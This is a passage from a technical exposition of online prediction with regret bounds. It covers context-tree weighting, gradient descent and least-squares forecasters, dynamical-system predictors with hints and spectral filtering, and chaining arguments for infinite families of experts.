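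Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi run exponential weights over all trees up to a maximum depth D, with starting weights that favour small trees. A tree's starting weight is the probability of producing it with fair coin flips, using one flip at each node above depth D to decide whether to stop or branch, and one at each leaf to choose between 0 and 1. The 11-leaf tree takes 30 flips when D = 10, so its starting weight is 2^(−30). With a learning rate tuned for trees of this size, the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most √(5,000 · 30 ln 2), or about 322. If predicting well requires a tree with all 1,024 contexts, the best bound is about 2,664, compared with 1,884 for the plain order-10 method.

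As with the Markov rules, the forecaster never lists the trees. For each node v it keeps the combined weight W(v) of everything that could hang from that node. At depth D this is the average weight A(v) of "always 0" and "always 1" in that context. Above depth D it is

W(v) = ½ A(v) + ½ W(v0) W(v1),

where v0 and v1 are the two branches. The product appears because any subtree on one side can go with any subtree on the other. Each new bit changes only the D + 1 nodes on the path for the current context, which is 11 of the 2,047 nodes when D = 10. To predict, the forecaster uses the same recursion to find what share of the weight belongs to trees that predict 1 in the current context.

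The best-known method of this kind is context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995 for data compression, where the natural loss is log loss. Regret can be much smaller under log loss than under absolute loss. *The Exhaustive Peres Transform* (2026) gives a related context-tree code whose regret against every order-k Markov model is of order 2^k log T on every sequence, compared with √(2^k T) under absolute loss. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) uses context-tree weighting with contexts of up to 20 bits to evaluate computer-generated text, and *bacontrees* (2026), an R package, includes it as a special case of a broader family of weightings. *Soft Bayesian Context Tree Models for Real-Valued Time Series* (2026) proposes a related model for series of real numbers rather than symbols.

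In *On Context–Tree Prediction of Individual Sequences*, Ziv and Merhav (2018) let the comparator's number of contexts, S, grow with T. They prove that a forecaster can match the best context-tree predictor's error rate on all sequences if and only if S/T tends to zero. Their forecaster lengthens a context only after seeing it often enough, and its excess error rate is of order (S/T)^(1/3). Running every tree as an expert can do better in some cases, but Ziv and Merhav consider this extremely complex to implement.

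The limit arises because their comparators can use part of their memory to store the start of the sequence. Over 10,000 rounds, a comparator with 1,001 states can store the first 1,000 bits and then predict 0 for the rest. If the first 1,000 bits are coin flips and the rest are zeros, some comparator makes no errors, while every forecaster makes at least 500 on average.

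## Strategies that are linear in the past

The methods for finite families require a list of strategies, or at least a way to sum over one. The strategy "predict −0.9 times the last outcome" belongs to a family with one strategy for every real coefficient, so no finite list can contain the whole family. But if the prediction is linear in the coefficients, the forecaster can learn them directly, and competing with the strategies reduces to competing with a fixed action.

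Suppose that before each round the forecaster computes a vector xₜ of features from the past, such as the last k outcomes. A strategy is then a coefficient vector θ that predicts the inner product ⟨θ, xₜ⟩. Its loss in round t is

fₜ(θ) = ℓ(⟨θ, xₜ⟩, yₜ).

After the round, xₜ and yₜ are just numbers, so fₜ is an ordinary function of θ. A forecaster that chooses a vector θₜ and predicts ⟨θₜ, xₜ⟩ therefore has

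Regret = Σₜ fₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σₜ fₜ(θ),

which is its regret against the best fixed vector. The dependence on the past has moved into the functions fₜ. This does no harm, because the standard methods for fixed vectors allow an opponent to choose each function after seeing all the forecaster's earlier vectors. The reduction does require the same features for every θ, and a loss that is convex in the prediction, so that fₜ is convex in θ.

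### A fixed number of past outcomes

Han and colleagues work out the case of strategies that look back k rounds under linear loss. The outcomes are vectors of length at most 1, and so is θ = (a₁, …, aₖ), which predicts a₁yₜ₋₁ + … + aₖyₜ₋ₖ, with zeros in place of outcomes before the first round. Its loss is

⟨a₁yₜ₋₁ + … + aₖyₜ₋ₖ, yₜ⟩ = ⟨θ, gₜ⟩, where gₜ = (⟨yₜ₋₁, yₜ⟩, …, ⟨yₜ₋ₖ, yₜ⟩).

The forecaster runs gradient descent from the zero vector. After each round it moves from θₜ to θₜ − ηgₜ, or to the nearest point in the unit ball if θₜ − ηgₜ lies outside it. Its regret is at most √(kT).

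To prove this, note that every coordinate of gₜ lies between −1 and 1, so ‖gₜ‖² ≤ k. Moving to the nearest point of the ball never increases the distance to another point of the ball. For every θ in the ball, then,

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, θₜ − θ⟩ + η²k.

Add this up over all rounds. The squared distances cancel except for the first, which is at most 1, and the last, which is not negative. What remains is

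Σₜ ⟨gₜ, θₜ − θ⟩ ≤ 1/(2η) + ηkT/2.

The left side is the regret against θ, and η = 1/√(kT) makes the right side √(kT). ∎

The four rules that use only the last bit fit into this scheme. We code the bits as signs, −1 for 0 and 1 for 1. The forecaster predicts a number q between −1 and 1, and its loss is |q − s|/2 when the sign is s, which is the absolute loss on this new scale. With two features, the constant 1 and the last sign, "always 1" is the vector (1, 0), "always 0" is (−1, 0), copying the last bit is (0, 1), and predicting its opposite is (0, −1).

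All four rules lie on the unit circle. The gradient of the loss has length at most √2/2, so the same proof gives regret of at most √(T/2), or about 22 in 1,000 rounds, compared with 26 for exponential weights over the four rules. If q falls outside [−1, 1], the forecaster can replace it with the nearer endpoint, which never raises the loss. On the alternating sequence, the forecaster's total loss is about 12.

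Allowing negative coefficients weakens the regret bound when k is large. Averages of the last k bits have no negative coefficients, and their regret bound over 10,000 rounds was 107 for k = 10 and 186 for k = 1,000. Gradient descent over the whole unit ball guarantees ½√(kT), which is 158 for k = 10 and 1,581 for k = 1,000. When k = T, √(kT) equals T and the bound is useless, so strategies that use the full history need tighter limits on their coefficients.

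Squared loss allows much smaller regret, because its curvature makes a wrong θ easier to detect. Volodya Vovk, and independently Katy Azoury and Manfred Warmuth, proposed a forecaster that in each round chooses the θ with the smallest value of

λ‖θ‖² + Σ (⟨θ, xₛ⟩ − yₛ)² + ⟨θ, xₜ⟩²,

where the sum runs over past rounds s and λ > 0 is a constant. The last term acts as if the coming outcome were 0, and so pulls the prediction slightly towards 0. For d features and outcomes between −Y and Y, the regret against any θ is at most

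λ‖θ‖² + Y² d ln(1 + Σₜ‖xₜ‖²/(λd)).

This is a special case of a theorem in *Online Nonstochastic Prediction* (Pai and Zheng, 2026). With λ = 1 and ten features between −1 and 1, the second term is about 92 after 10,000 rounds and 138 after a million. θ can be any size, and a large θ need not increase the bound much, because a smaller λ reduces the first term and raises the second only logarithmically.

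### Predictors with an internal state

Many practical forecasting rules don't work from a fixed window. They maintain an estimate of some hidden quantity and correct it after each observation. The usual model behind them is a linear dynamical system, which has a hidden state vector zₜ and produces outcomes by

zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + wₜ and yₜ = Czₜ + vₜ.

Here A and C are fixed matrices, and wₜ and vₜ are disturbances. For a car on a straight road, the state might contain position and speed, and yₜ might be an inaccurate reading of the position.

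A Luenberger predictor keeps an estimate ẑₜ of the state, predicts pₜ = Cẑₜ, and then updates the estimate to

ẑₜ₊₁ = Aẑₜ + L(yₜ − pₜ).

The matrix L, called the gain, controls how strongly the estimate reacts to the latest error. The Kalman filter uses the gain that is optimal for Gaussian disturbances with known statistics, and the H-infinity filter uses one designed for the worst case. Real disturbances may fit neither assumption, so Pai and Zheng compare the forecaster with the gain that is best in hindsight.

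The simplest example has A = C = 1. The update is then ẑₜ₊₁ = (1 − L)ẑₜ + Lyₜ, and substituting it into itself repeatedly gives

pₜ = Lyₜ₋₁ + L(1 − L)yₜ₋₂ + L(1 − L)²yₜ₋₃ + …

This is exponential smoothing, an average of all past outcomes with geometrically decreasing weights. In general, with A_L = A − LC, the coefficient of the outcome from k + 1 rounds ago is C A_Lᵏ L.

In exponential smoothing, the prediction is linear in the past outcomes but not in the smoothing parameter L, so the reduction from strategies to vectors does not apply to L. The coefficient of the fifth most recent outcome is L(1 − L)⁴, and the loss is therefore not a convex function of L.

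*Improper learning* avoids this difficulty by letting the forecaster use predictors outside the comparison class. The forecaster gives each of the last H outcomes its own coefficient and searches over all vectors of H coefficients, most of which correspond to no gain. Every gain corresponds to one of these vectors, except that the vector omits outcomes from more than H rounds ago. Low regret against the best vector therefore implies low regret against the best gain. The larger class has H unknowns, compared with one for exponential smoothing, but the loss is convex in them.

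The window can be short because old outcomes have little weight. With L = 0.2, the weights beyond the first H add up to 0.8ᴴ. If the outcomes lie between −1 and 1, 42 terms are enough to bring the error below 1/10,000, and 62 terms are enough to bring it below 1/1,000,000.

Pai and Zheng prove a general version that also covers outcomes that grow over time. They consider gains for which the powers A_Lᵏ shrink at least as fast as a constant times (1 − γ)ᵏ. The outcomes may grow as fast as (1 + t)ʳ, where r is 1 for a level that adds up its disturbances and 2 for a position whose speed does so. The error from cutting off the sum is then at most a constant times

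(1 + t)ʳ (1 − γ)ᴴ.

Let H be (r + 1) ln(1 + T)/γ, rounded up. Since (1 − γ)ᴴ ≤ exp(−γH) ≤ (1 + T)^(−r−1), the error in each round is at most a constant divided by 1 + T, so the total error over T rounds is at most a constant. For γ = 0.2, r = 1 and T = 10,000, H is 93.

### Hints for growing outcomes

The bound for squared loss contains Y², where Y is the largest outcome. A level that is the sum of its disturbances can reach 1,000 after 1,000 rounds even if no disturbance exceeds 1, which would make Y² a million.

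Pai and Zheng solve this problem with a hint qₜ, a rough guess of yₜ that the forecaster computes from the past. In round t the forecaster chooses the θ that minimises

λ‖θ‖² + Σ (⟨θ, xₛ⟩ − yₛ)² + (⟨θ, xₜ⟩ − qₜ)²,

again with the sum over past rounds. In later rounds the actual outcome yₜ replaces the hint. If every hint is within D of the outcome, the regret is at most

λ‖θ‖² + D² d ln(1 + Σₜ‖xₜ‖²/(λd)).

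Setting every hint to 0 gives the earlier forecaster and bound. With good hints, the growth of the outcomes affects only the logarithm.

The reason is visible in the loss itself. Write Δₜ = yₜ − qₜ for the error of the hint. Then

(⟨θ, xₜ⟩ − yₜ)² = (⟨θ, xₜ⟩ − qₜ)² − 2Δₜ⟨θ, xₜ⟩ + terms without θ.

The forecaster knows the first term before it predicts and has already included it in the minimisation. Only the linear term is new, and its slope is proportional to Δₜ. With Gₜ = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₜxₜᵀ, Pai and Zheng show that round t adds at most Δₜ² xₜᵀGₜ⁻¹xₜ to the regret. The factor multiplying Δₜ² is at most ln(det Gₜ / det Gₜ₋₁). Over all rounds, these logarithms sum to ln(det G_T / det G₀), which is at most the logarithmic term in the bound.

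If the forecaster knows A and C, any Luenberger predictor with a stable A_L can supply the hints, however badly tuned its gain. The error eₜ of its state estimate follows eₜ₊₁ = A_L eₜ + wₜ − Lvₜ, so the effect of each disturbance decays geometrically. The hints therefore stay within a fixed distance of the outcomes, even when the outcomes grow without limit. The regret against the best gain in the class is then of order log² T, where one logarithm comes from the number of features H and the other from the bound.

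Without A and C, the hint can be the outcome from two rounds ago, provided that A is diagonalisable and its eigenvalues are real numbers between −1 and 1. A disturbance in a component with eigenvalue α contributes αˢ to the outcome s rounds later. Subtracting the outcome from two rounds earlier multiplies this by a factor of α² − 1 once the first two rounds have passed, and for |α| < 1 the absolute values add up to

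(1 − α²)(1 + |α| + |α|² + …) = 1 + |α| ≤ 2.

The factor is zero for the components whose effects never fade, those with α = 1 and α = −1. For r = 2, the hint 2yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₄ works the same way. Higher values of r need more terms, and the measurement noise in the hint's error can grow as fast as 2ʳ.

In this version, the forecaster must still know that the eigenvalues are real, and it needs an upper bound on r and a value for γ to choose H. The disturbances must stay within fixed limits but can otherwise be arbitrary. Any bounded sequence of outcomes therefore meets the assumptions, since vₜ alone could have produced it, but outcomes can grow only in ways that the system allows.

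Pai and Zheng leave open the case of unknown systems with complex eigenvalues of absolute value 1, which produce oscillations that never die out, like a seasonal cycle. If the cycle advances by an angle ω each round, the hint 2cos(ω)yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ removes it. For a cycle of 12 rounds, the first coefficient is about 1.73. But the forecaster has to know ω to compute the hint, and no fixed set of coefficients works for every angle.

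Pai and Zheng simulated a system with eigenvalues 1 and −1, using disturbances that combined a constant bias with a sine wave. The total losses of the Kalman and H-infinity filters grew linearly, while the errors of the hint-based forecasters fell to a low level. The hint yₜ₋₂ did better than the one computed from the true A and C. The system had only two state variables, and the disturbances did not fit the assumptions of either fixed filter.

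### Long memory and spectral filtering

Some systems respond to an external input uₜ, as a room's temperature responds to the heating. Without disturbances, the state of such a system follows zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Buₜ, and its outcome is a weighted sum of past inputs. If A has an eigenvalue α, part of each input's influence is multiplied by α every round. For α = 0.999, that part takes about 9,200 rounds to fall to 1/10,000 of its initial size. A short window of past inputs would omit most of the influence, and a window of 9,200 inputs would have too many coefficients to learn in 10,000 rounds.

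*Learning Linear Dynamical Systems via Spectral Filtering* (Hazan, Singh and Zhang, 2017) replaces the window with a small number of fixed weighted sums of all past inputs. Its comparator predicts the last outcome plus the change that a linear dynamical system computes from the inputs. It includes the last outcome because a fixed system that does not use the outcomes would accumulate errors even under random noise. The system's transition matrix A must be symmetric, with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, although a change to the inputs also allows negative eigenvalues.

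In this comparator, a component with eigenvalue α gives the input from i rounds ago a weight proportional to (α − 1)αⁱ⁻¹. There is a different sequence of weights for every α, but all of them lie very close to a space with few dimensions. To find that space, Hazan and colleagues multiply the ith and jth weights and integrate over α from 0 to 1, which gives a matrix with entries

2/((i + j)³ − (i + j)).

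The eigenvalues of this matrix fall exponentially. For T = 1,000, the 27th is about 10⁻¹⁶. The forecaster uses the leading eigenvectors as filters. Each one gives a list of weights for the past inputs, and the weighted sums become features, along with the last outcome and the two latest inputs. The forecaster then runs gradient descent on the squared loss.

The regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, however close the eigenvalues are to 1. The guarantee holds for any sequence in which the inputs are bounded and the outcomes change by a bounded amount per round. Hazan and colleagues note that exponential weights over a fine grid of systems would achieve nearly the same regret, but the grid would be exponentially large.

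*Spectral Filtering for General Linear Dynamical Systems* (2018) extends the method to nonsymmetric matrices. Its regret bound is of order √T plus a multiple of the loss that unpredictable disturbances cause. *Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) combines spectral filtering with Luenberger predictors. The resulting algorithm competes with the best high-dimensional Luenberger predictor whose eigenvalues suit the filters.

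### Combining outcomes to cancel old inputs

Past outcomes can also stand in for a long record of inputs. If an input from s rounds ago contributes bαˢ to the current outcome, then its contribution to

yₜ + c₁yₜ₋₁ + … + cₙyₜ₋ₙ

is bαˢ⁻ⁿP(α) for s ≥ n, where P(α) = αⁿ + c₁αⁿ⁻¹ + … + cₙ. Coefficients that make P(α) small for every possible α therefore remove nearly all the influence of old inputs, whatever the system is. The common practice of forecasting changes instead of levels uses P(α) = α − 1, which is zero only at α = 1. The hint yₜ₋₂ corresponds to α² − 1.

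Marsden and Hazan (2025), in *Universal Sequence Preconditioning*, take the coefficients c₁, …, cₙ from the Chebyshev polynomial, scaled so that its leading term is αⁿ. Among polynomials with that leading term, it has the smallest maximum absolute value on the interval from −1 to 1. That maximum is 2^(1−n), which is less than two in a million for n = 20. For n = 2 the polynomial is α² − ½. The forecaster predicts −c₁yₜ₋₁ − … − cₙyₜ₋ₙ plus a weighted sum of the latest inputs, and learns only the weights of the inputs.

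The comparator here is the system that generated the outcomes, without disturbances. Because that system predicts perfectly, the regret is the forecaster's total loss. This guarantee is weaker than the one for spectral filtering, which holds even if no linear system fits the data. But the bound depends on the number of state variables only through logarithms and the scale of the system, and A need not be symmetric, though its eigenvalues must be almost real. The average absolute error is of order T^(−2/13), up to logarithmic factors. This rate is slow, since T^(−2/13) is still about 0.12 after a million rounds.

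The Chebyshev coefficients grow exponentially with n, and the regret bound of gradient descent grows in proportion to their size. *The Power of Second Order Methods for Sequence Preconditioning* (Marsden and Hazan, 2026) instead uses the least-squares forecaster of Vovk, Azoury and Warmuth, whose regret depends only logarithmically on that size. The forecaster's features are the last n outcomes and inputs, with n of order log T, and it learns all the coefficients. The Chebyshev polynomial is used only in the proof, to show that a good θ exists. For bounded outcomes and real eigenvalues, the total squared loss is of order log² T.

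In simulations with 100 state variables, fixed Chebyshev coefficients worked better than learned ones, although the new theorem is about learned coefficients. Gradient methods stopped improving at about n = 14, while least squares improved up to n = 20.

The 2026 result also allows complex eigenvalues anywhere in the unit disc except within an angle δ of the negative real axis, with a total loss of order δ⁻⁴ log² T. Some such restriction is necessary. In a loop with d positions, where each input reappears after d rounds, the eigenvalues are spread evenly around the unit circle, and any accurate predictor with a finite window needs a memory of order d. Pai and Zheng's problem remains open because Marsden and Hazan's results assume no disturbances and bounded outcomes.

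A system may also have many components that are easy to handle and a few that are not. Ran-Milo, Assos and Hazan (2026), in *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems*, use spectral filters for real components that fade slowly, a short window of inputs for those that fade quickly, and k past outcomes for the k remaining ones, which may oscillate or even grow exponentially. The number of coefficients is proportional to k, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the total number of state variables. The comparator is again the system behind the data, and the outcomes must stay bounded, for example because a pilot is steadying a helicopter that would be unstable without control.

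### The cost of each lag

Cutting off the past after a fixed number of rounds treats every coefficient inside the window alike. Aggarwal (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction*, calculates how much each lag costs when the influence of the past fades but never stops. The inputs U₁, U₂, … are random signs, and the next outcome is 1 with probability

σ(θ₁Uₜ + θ₂Uₜ₋₁ + θ₃Uₜ₋₂ + …), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

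The forecaster doesn't know the coefficients, but it knows that |θⱼ| is at most rⱼ, and the limits rⱼ have a finite sum B. The loss is log loss. Define

Γ_T = Σⱼ ln(1 + (T − j + 1)rⱼ²), with j running from 1 to T.

Aggarwal proves that the smallest regret a forecaster can guarantee is between 0.0074 Γ_T/max(1, B²) and Γ_T/2. The constants in these bounds are far apart, but for a fixed B the bounds show that this regret grows at the same rate as Γ_T.

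Lag j affects T − j + 1 predictions, and that many observations determine θⱼ to within about 1/√(T − j + 1). If rⱼ is much larger than this, lag j adds about ln(rⱼ√(T − j + 1)) to Γ_T, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the range of possible values to the achievable accuracy. If rⱼ is much smaller, the data provide little information about θⱼ, and learning it adds about as much regret as ignoring it.

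When the influence fades exponentially, with rⱼ = Ae^(−αj), the terms decrease by about 2α from one lag to the next, starting near ln(A²T) and reaching zero after about ln(A²T)/(2α) lags. Half of their sum is

ln²(A²T)/(8α),

and Aggarwal shows that the minimax regret approaches this value. When the influence fades polynomially, with rⱼ = Aj⁻ˢ and s > 1, about (A²T)^(1/(2s)) lags have a noticeable effect, and the regret grows at that rate. The table compares the upper bound Γ_T/2 for one example of each.

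| Rounds | rⱼ = e^(−j/2) | rⱼ = 1/j² |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 million | 45 | 65 |
| 100 million | 81 | 216 |

In these results, regret is measured against the true random source and averaged over its outcomes. The best coefficients in hindsight are a harder standard, because they also fit chance patterns in the data. A regret bound against them on every sequence would imply a bound against the true source, but Aggarwal's results do not establish the converse. These predictors also respond to outside inputs, which are independent of the outcomes, rather than to the outcomes themselves.

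Part of the analysis nevertheless applies to arbitrary sequences. Aggarwal also gives a practical forecaster, which keeps only the lags with (T − j + 1)rⱼ² ≥ 1, scales the input at each lag by rⱼ, and runs the online Newton step. This method is related to least squares and also suits log loss. For rⱼ = 1/j² and a million rounds, the forecaster keeps the first 31 lags. For a fixed B and any signs and outcomes, the lemma behind it bounds the regret against the best permitted coefficients for those lags, chosen in hindsight, by a constant times Γ_T. The random inputs matter only for the loss from the dropped lags.

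## Infinite families and the similarity of strategies

For families whose predictions are not linear in a list of coefficients, the general tool is still exponential weights. Its regret bound, √((T/2) ln N), depends on the family only through the number of strategies N, so it is useless for an infinite family.

Even for a finite family, the number of experts can be a poor guide to the achievable regret. Suppose one expert predicts 0 in the first round and another predicts 1, and they agree in every later round. A forecaster that predicts 1/2 in the first round and then copies them has regret 1/2 however long the game lasts, and no forecaster can guarantee less. The bound for exponential weights over 10,000 rounds is 59. Han and colleagues conclude that an "effective number" of experts must matter, one that doesn't count two experts with similar predictions as two.

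### An exact formula for static experts

Similarity is easiest to measure for static experts, since each is just a list of T predictions f₁, …, f_T. In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi published an exact formula for the minimax regret against any class of such lists when outcomes are 0 or 1 and the loss is absolute. They derived it by working backwards from the last round.

Let B(y) be the best expert's total loss on a full sequence y. After t rounds, let Rₜ be the smallest value that the forecaster can guarantee for its loss in the remaining rounds minus B(y). At the end of the game R_T = −B(y), and the minimax regret is R₀. Before round t, write a for the value of Rₜ if the next outcome is 0, and b for its value if the next outcome is 1. The forecaster chooses p to minimise the larger of

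p + a and 1 − p + b.

These are equal at p = (1 + b − a)/2, where both are (a + b + 1)/2. This p is a valid prediction if a and b differ by at most 1.

For static experts, a and b always differ by at most 1. Changing one outcome changes each expert's loss by at most 1, so it changes B(y) by at most 1. This proves the claim for the last round. In earlier rounds, a and b are averages over all possible continuations, plus the same constant. Each sequence with a 0 in the current round can be paired with one that differs only in having a 1 there, so the averages also differ by at most 1.

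Each step back therefore averages over the two outcomes and adds 1/2. After T steps,

minimax regret = T/2 − E[B(Y)],

where Y is a sequence of fair coin flips. Now code the flips as random signs Zₜ, with 1 for an outcome of 1 and −1 for an outcome of 0, and put the predictions on the same scale with gₜ = 2fₜ − 1. The loss in round t is (1 − gₜZₜ)/2, so

minimax regret = ½ E[max Σₜ gₜZₜ],

where the maximum is over the experts in the class. ∎

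The expectation measures how well some member of the class can match pure noise. Up to scaling, it is a Rademacher average, which probabilists had studied in detail before anyone connected it with prediction.

For Cover's class of "always 0" and "always 1", gₜ is either −1 in every round or 1 in every round, so the minimax regret is ½ E|Z₁ + … + Z_T|. Standard inequalities place it between √(T/8) and √T/2. For 100 rounds, these bounds are about 3.5 and 5 extra mistakes. The exact value is 3.98, consistent with Cover's limit of about 0.4√T.

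The derivation also gives the optimal forecaster, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit to T. H. Chung. In Cover's case, its prediction is the probability that ones will outnumber zeros, excluding the current round, if coin flips decide the later rounds. A tie counts as half. With 27 ones and 22 zeros after 49 of 100 rounds, the forecaster predicts 0.76. With the same lead after 89 rounds, it predicts 0.95, because fewer rounds remain in which the lead could disappear.

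For any two static experts f and f′, the formula becomes ½ E|Σₜ (fₜ − f′ₜ)Zₜ|. This is about 0.4 times the Euclidean distance between the lists,

D = √(Σₜ (fₜ − f′ₜ)²),

if the difference is spread over many rounds, and it always lies between D/√8 and D/2. Two experts that make opposite 0/1 predictions in 100 rounds and agree in the other 9,900 have D = 10 and minimax regret 3.98, as if the game had only 100 rounds.

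An infinite class can also have small regret. One example is the class of all lists whose values gₜ satisfy Σₜ gₜ² ≤ λ², with λ no larger than √T. The list that best matches the signs has gₜ = λZₜ/√T, so the minimax regret is exactly λ√T/2. With λ = 2 and T = 10,000, the regret is 100, even though each list contains 10,000 numbers. An expert in this class can predict 0 or 1 in four rounds and 1/2 in the rest, or deviate from 1/2 by 0.01 in every round.

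### Covering a class at one scale

The expected maximum is hard to calculate for most classes, but a finite approximation of the class gives a bound. A cover is a finite set of predictors such that every member of the class is close to one of them. If N predictors are enough to keep the total difference in predictions at r or less over the T rounds, exponential weights over the cover gives

Regret ≤ r + √((T/2) ln N).

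The best choice of r balances the two terms. A finer cover reduces the approximation error but contains more predictors.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider the infinite family of monotone static experts, whose predictions only rise or only fall over time, like a chance of frost that increases through the autumn. Rounding every prediction to one of 15 equally spaced levels changes it by at most 1/30, which adds up to at most 333 over 10,000 rounds. About 2 × 10⁴⁵ different lists of predictions remain, because a monotone list is determined by the times at which it changes level. Competing with all of them adds 723, which gives a regret bound of 1,056. This is close to the best bound that rounding at a single resolution can give. As the number of rounds T grows, the bound increases like T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of √T.

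### Chaining

A single cover treats its members as unrelated, although most of the 2 × 10⁴⁵ lists have near-duplicates. Chaining uses successively finer covers and counts only the corrections from each one to the next.

Suppose that at level k we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 2ᵏ equal parts and round each prediction to the midpoint of its part. At level 0 every prediction becomes 1/2. A prediction of 0.8 becomes 0.75 at level 1, 0.875 at level 2 and 0.8125 at level 3. Going from level k−1 to level k moves the rounded prediction up or down by 2^(−k−1), and adding all these corrections to 1/2 gives the original prediction.

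In the exact formula, the sum Σₜ gₜZₜ then splits into one sum for each level. The expected maximum of the total is at most the sum of the expected maxima. If a level has Nₖ different rounded lists, it contributes at most

2⁻ᵏ √((T/2) ln Nₖ).

Fine levels have many lists, but their corrections are small. For monotone experts, ln Nₖ is at most about 2ᵏ ln T, so level k contributes about 2^(−k/2) √((T/2) ln T). These terms shrink geometrically, so the bound is of order √(T log T).

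For the same class, a different proof gives a bound of the same order with a smaller constant. A monotone list is a mixture of lists that switch once from 0 to 1, switch once from 1 to 0, or never switch. There are 2T such lists, so the earlier result on mixtures gives a bound of √((T/2) ln 2T).

The exact formula shows that even the logarithm is unnecessary. Write Sₛ for the sum of the first s signs. For a list that switches after round s, the match with the noise is S_T − 2Sₛ or its negative. The largest of these values averages about 1.97√T, so the minimax regret is about 0.98√T. Koolen's figure of about 9 is for the same problem, with comparators that may switch once in 100 rounds.

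| Bound for monotone experts | T = 10,000 | T = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| One cover | 1,056 | 26,100 |
| Chaining over all levels | 410 | 5,200 |
| Mixtures of 2T switching lists | 223 | 2,693 |
| Minimax regret (approximate) | 98 | 984 |

Chaining can remove the logarithm too if the covers use Euclidean distance instead of the largest difference in any round. In general, with N(r) for the size of the smallest cover at distance r, the book by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi gives

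Regret ≤ 12 ∫ √(ln N(r)) dr,

with r running from 0 to √T/2. This is a version of Richard Dudley's entropy bound from probability theory, where ln N(r) goes by the name of metric entropy.

For experts that predict only 0 or 1, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use such covers to prove a bound of order √(dT). Here d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of rounds on which the class contains every pattern of zeros and ones. The class of lists with at most one switch contains all four patterns on two rounds but not 0, 1, 0 on three, so d = 2 and the bound is of order √T.

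Covers also give a lower bound on regret. If a class of static experts contains "always 0" and "always 1", its minimax regret is at least a fixed constant times r√(ln N(r)) for every r. Such a class is therefore hard to compete with if it contains many well-separated lists.

### A chained forecaster for adaptive strategies

When strategies react to the outcomes, how similar two of them are depends on the outcomes so far. "Always 1" and "predict 1 unless the last three bits were 0" make identical predictions on any sequence without three zeros in a row. If every bit is 0, they disagree from the fourth round on. The exact formula doesn't hold for such strategies either, so there is no expected maximum to apply chaining to.

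Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi instead build the chain into the forecaster. They define the distance between two strategies as the largest difference between their predictions in any round, after any possible history. With the rounding described above, the method has four steps:

1. For each level k, round every strategy's predictions to the midpoints of the 2ᵏ intervals. Strategies that round to the same value after every history become one.
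2. Turn each correction between levels k − 1 and k into an expert, which predicts 1 when the correction is upwards and 0 when it is downwards.
3. Run a separate copy of exponential weights over the experts at each level, using the actual outcomes to calculate their losses.
4. Multiply the prediction from level k by 2⁻ᵏ and add up the levels.

An expert at level k predicts the kth binary digit of a strategy's prediction. If a strategy predicts 0.8, which is 0.110011… in binary, the corresponding experts in that round predict 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on. The forecaster learns the leading digit, which matters most, from the smallest set of experts.

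The proof uses the fact that absolute loss is linear in the prediction when the outcome is 0 or 1. Because the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … add up to 1, the forecaster's loss is the weighted sum of the losses at the separate levels, and so is the loss of any strategy in the class. The regret is therefore the weighted sum of the regrets, which gives

Regret ≤ Σₖ 2⁻ᵏ √((T/2) ln Nₖ).

This matches the chaining bound for static experts, but now Nₖ counts strategies that differ after at least one history. ∎

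The forecaster does not need to compute the whole infinite sum. In round t, it can use only the first t − 1 levels and replace the rest with their midpoint, which adds at most 1 to the total regret.

In terms of the smallest cover at distance ε, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi write the bound as

Regret ≤ √(2T) ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε, with ε running from 0 to 1.

The constant √2 requires the corrections to be as small as those from rounding. For arbitrary covers they can be larger, and a version of the argument then gives the bound with a larger constant. The integral is finite if, as ε shrinks, ln N(ε) grows more slowly than 1/ε² by at least a small margin, so the regret against many infinite families still grows only as √T.

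Markov rules of order 5 that may predict any probability are one such family. Chaining, which counts the rounded strategies at each level, gives a regret bound of 449 over 10,000 rounds. The result on mixtures gives a better bound of 333, but it requires a finite set of strategies whose mixtures include the whole family, which chaining does not need.

*Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (Livni and Singla, 2026) uses a related forecaster for a different problem. An adversary fixes T labelled examples, and the forecaster sees a random fraction p of them as a preview before labelling the rest in the adversary's order. The forecaster builds a coarse predictor from a small part of the preview and finer ones from larger parts. One expert algorithm learns the coarse prediction, and a separate one learns each correction.

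A correction adds to the regret mainly in rounds where it changes the prediction, and such rounds become rarer at finer levels. For a class with VC dimension d, the expected excess loss is of order d/p + √(dT). Livni and Singla prove that this is the best possible rate. Treating the finest predictors as unrelated experts would add a logarithmic factor inside the square root.

### What closeness on every history misses

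Requiring strategies to be close after every history can make a family look much larger than it is. For example, a family might contain 1,024 strategies, one for each string of ten bits. Each strategy predicts 0 for the first ten rounds. After that, it always predicts 1 if the first ten outcomes matched its string, and always predicts 0 otherwise.

Any two of these strategies disagree completely after some history, so all 1,024 count in the chaining bound, which is 186 for 10,000 rounds. But once the first ten outcomes are known, one strategy predicts 1 and the others predict 0. The forecaster can copy the strategies for ten rounds and then play Cover's game with two fixed actions, for a regret of about 40. With strings of 1,000 bits, the chaining bound rises to 1,862, while the minimax regret falls to about 38 because fewer rounds remain after the first 1,000.

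Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi avoid this problem with a single cover, in which the predictor that represents a strategy can depend on the outcome sequence. This is allowed because the regret bound has to hold for one sequence at a time. The two predictors "always 0" and "0 for ten rounds, then 1" are then enough for the whole family. On any sequence, each of the 1,024 strategies agrees with one of them in every round, and exponential weights over the two has regret of at most 59.

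The chained forecaster lacks this freedom because it must define every correction before the outcomes are revealed. *A Chaining Algorithm for Online Nonparametric Regression* (2015) develops an explicit chained forecaster for regression. It too uses ordinary covers, and it leaves the smaller covers that depend on the history to future work.

### Random signs as a lower bound

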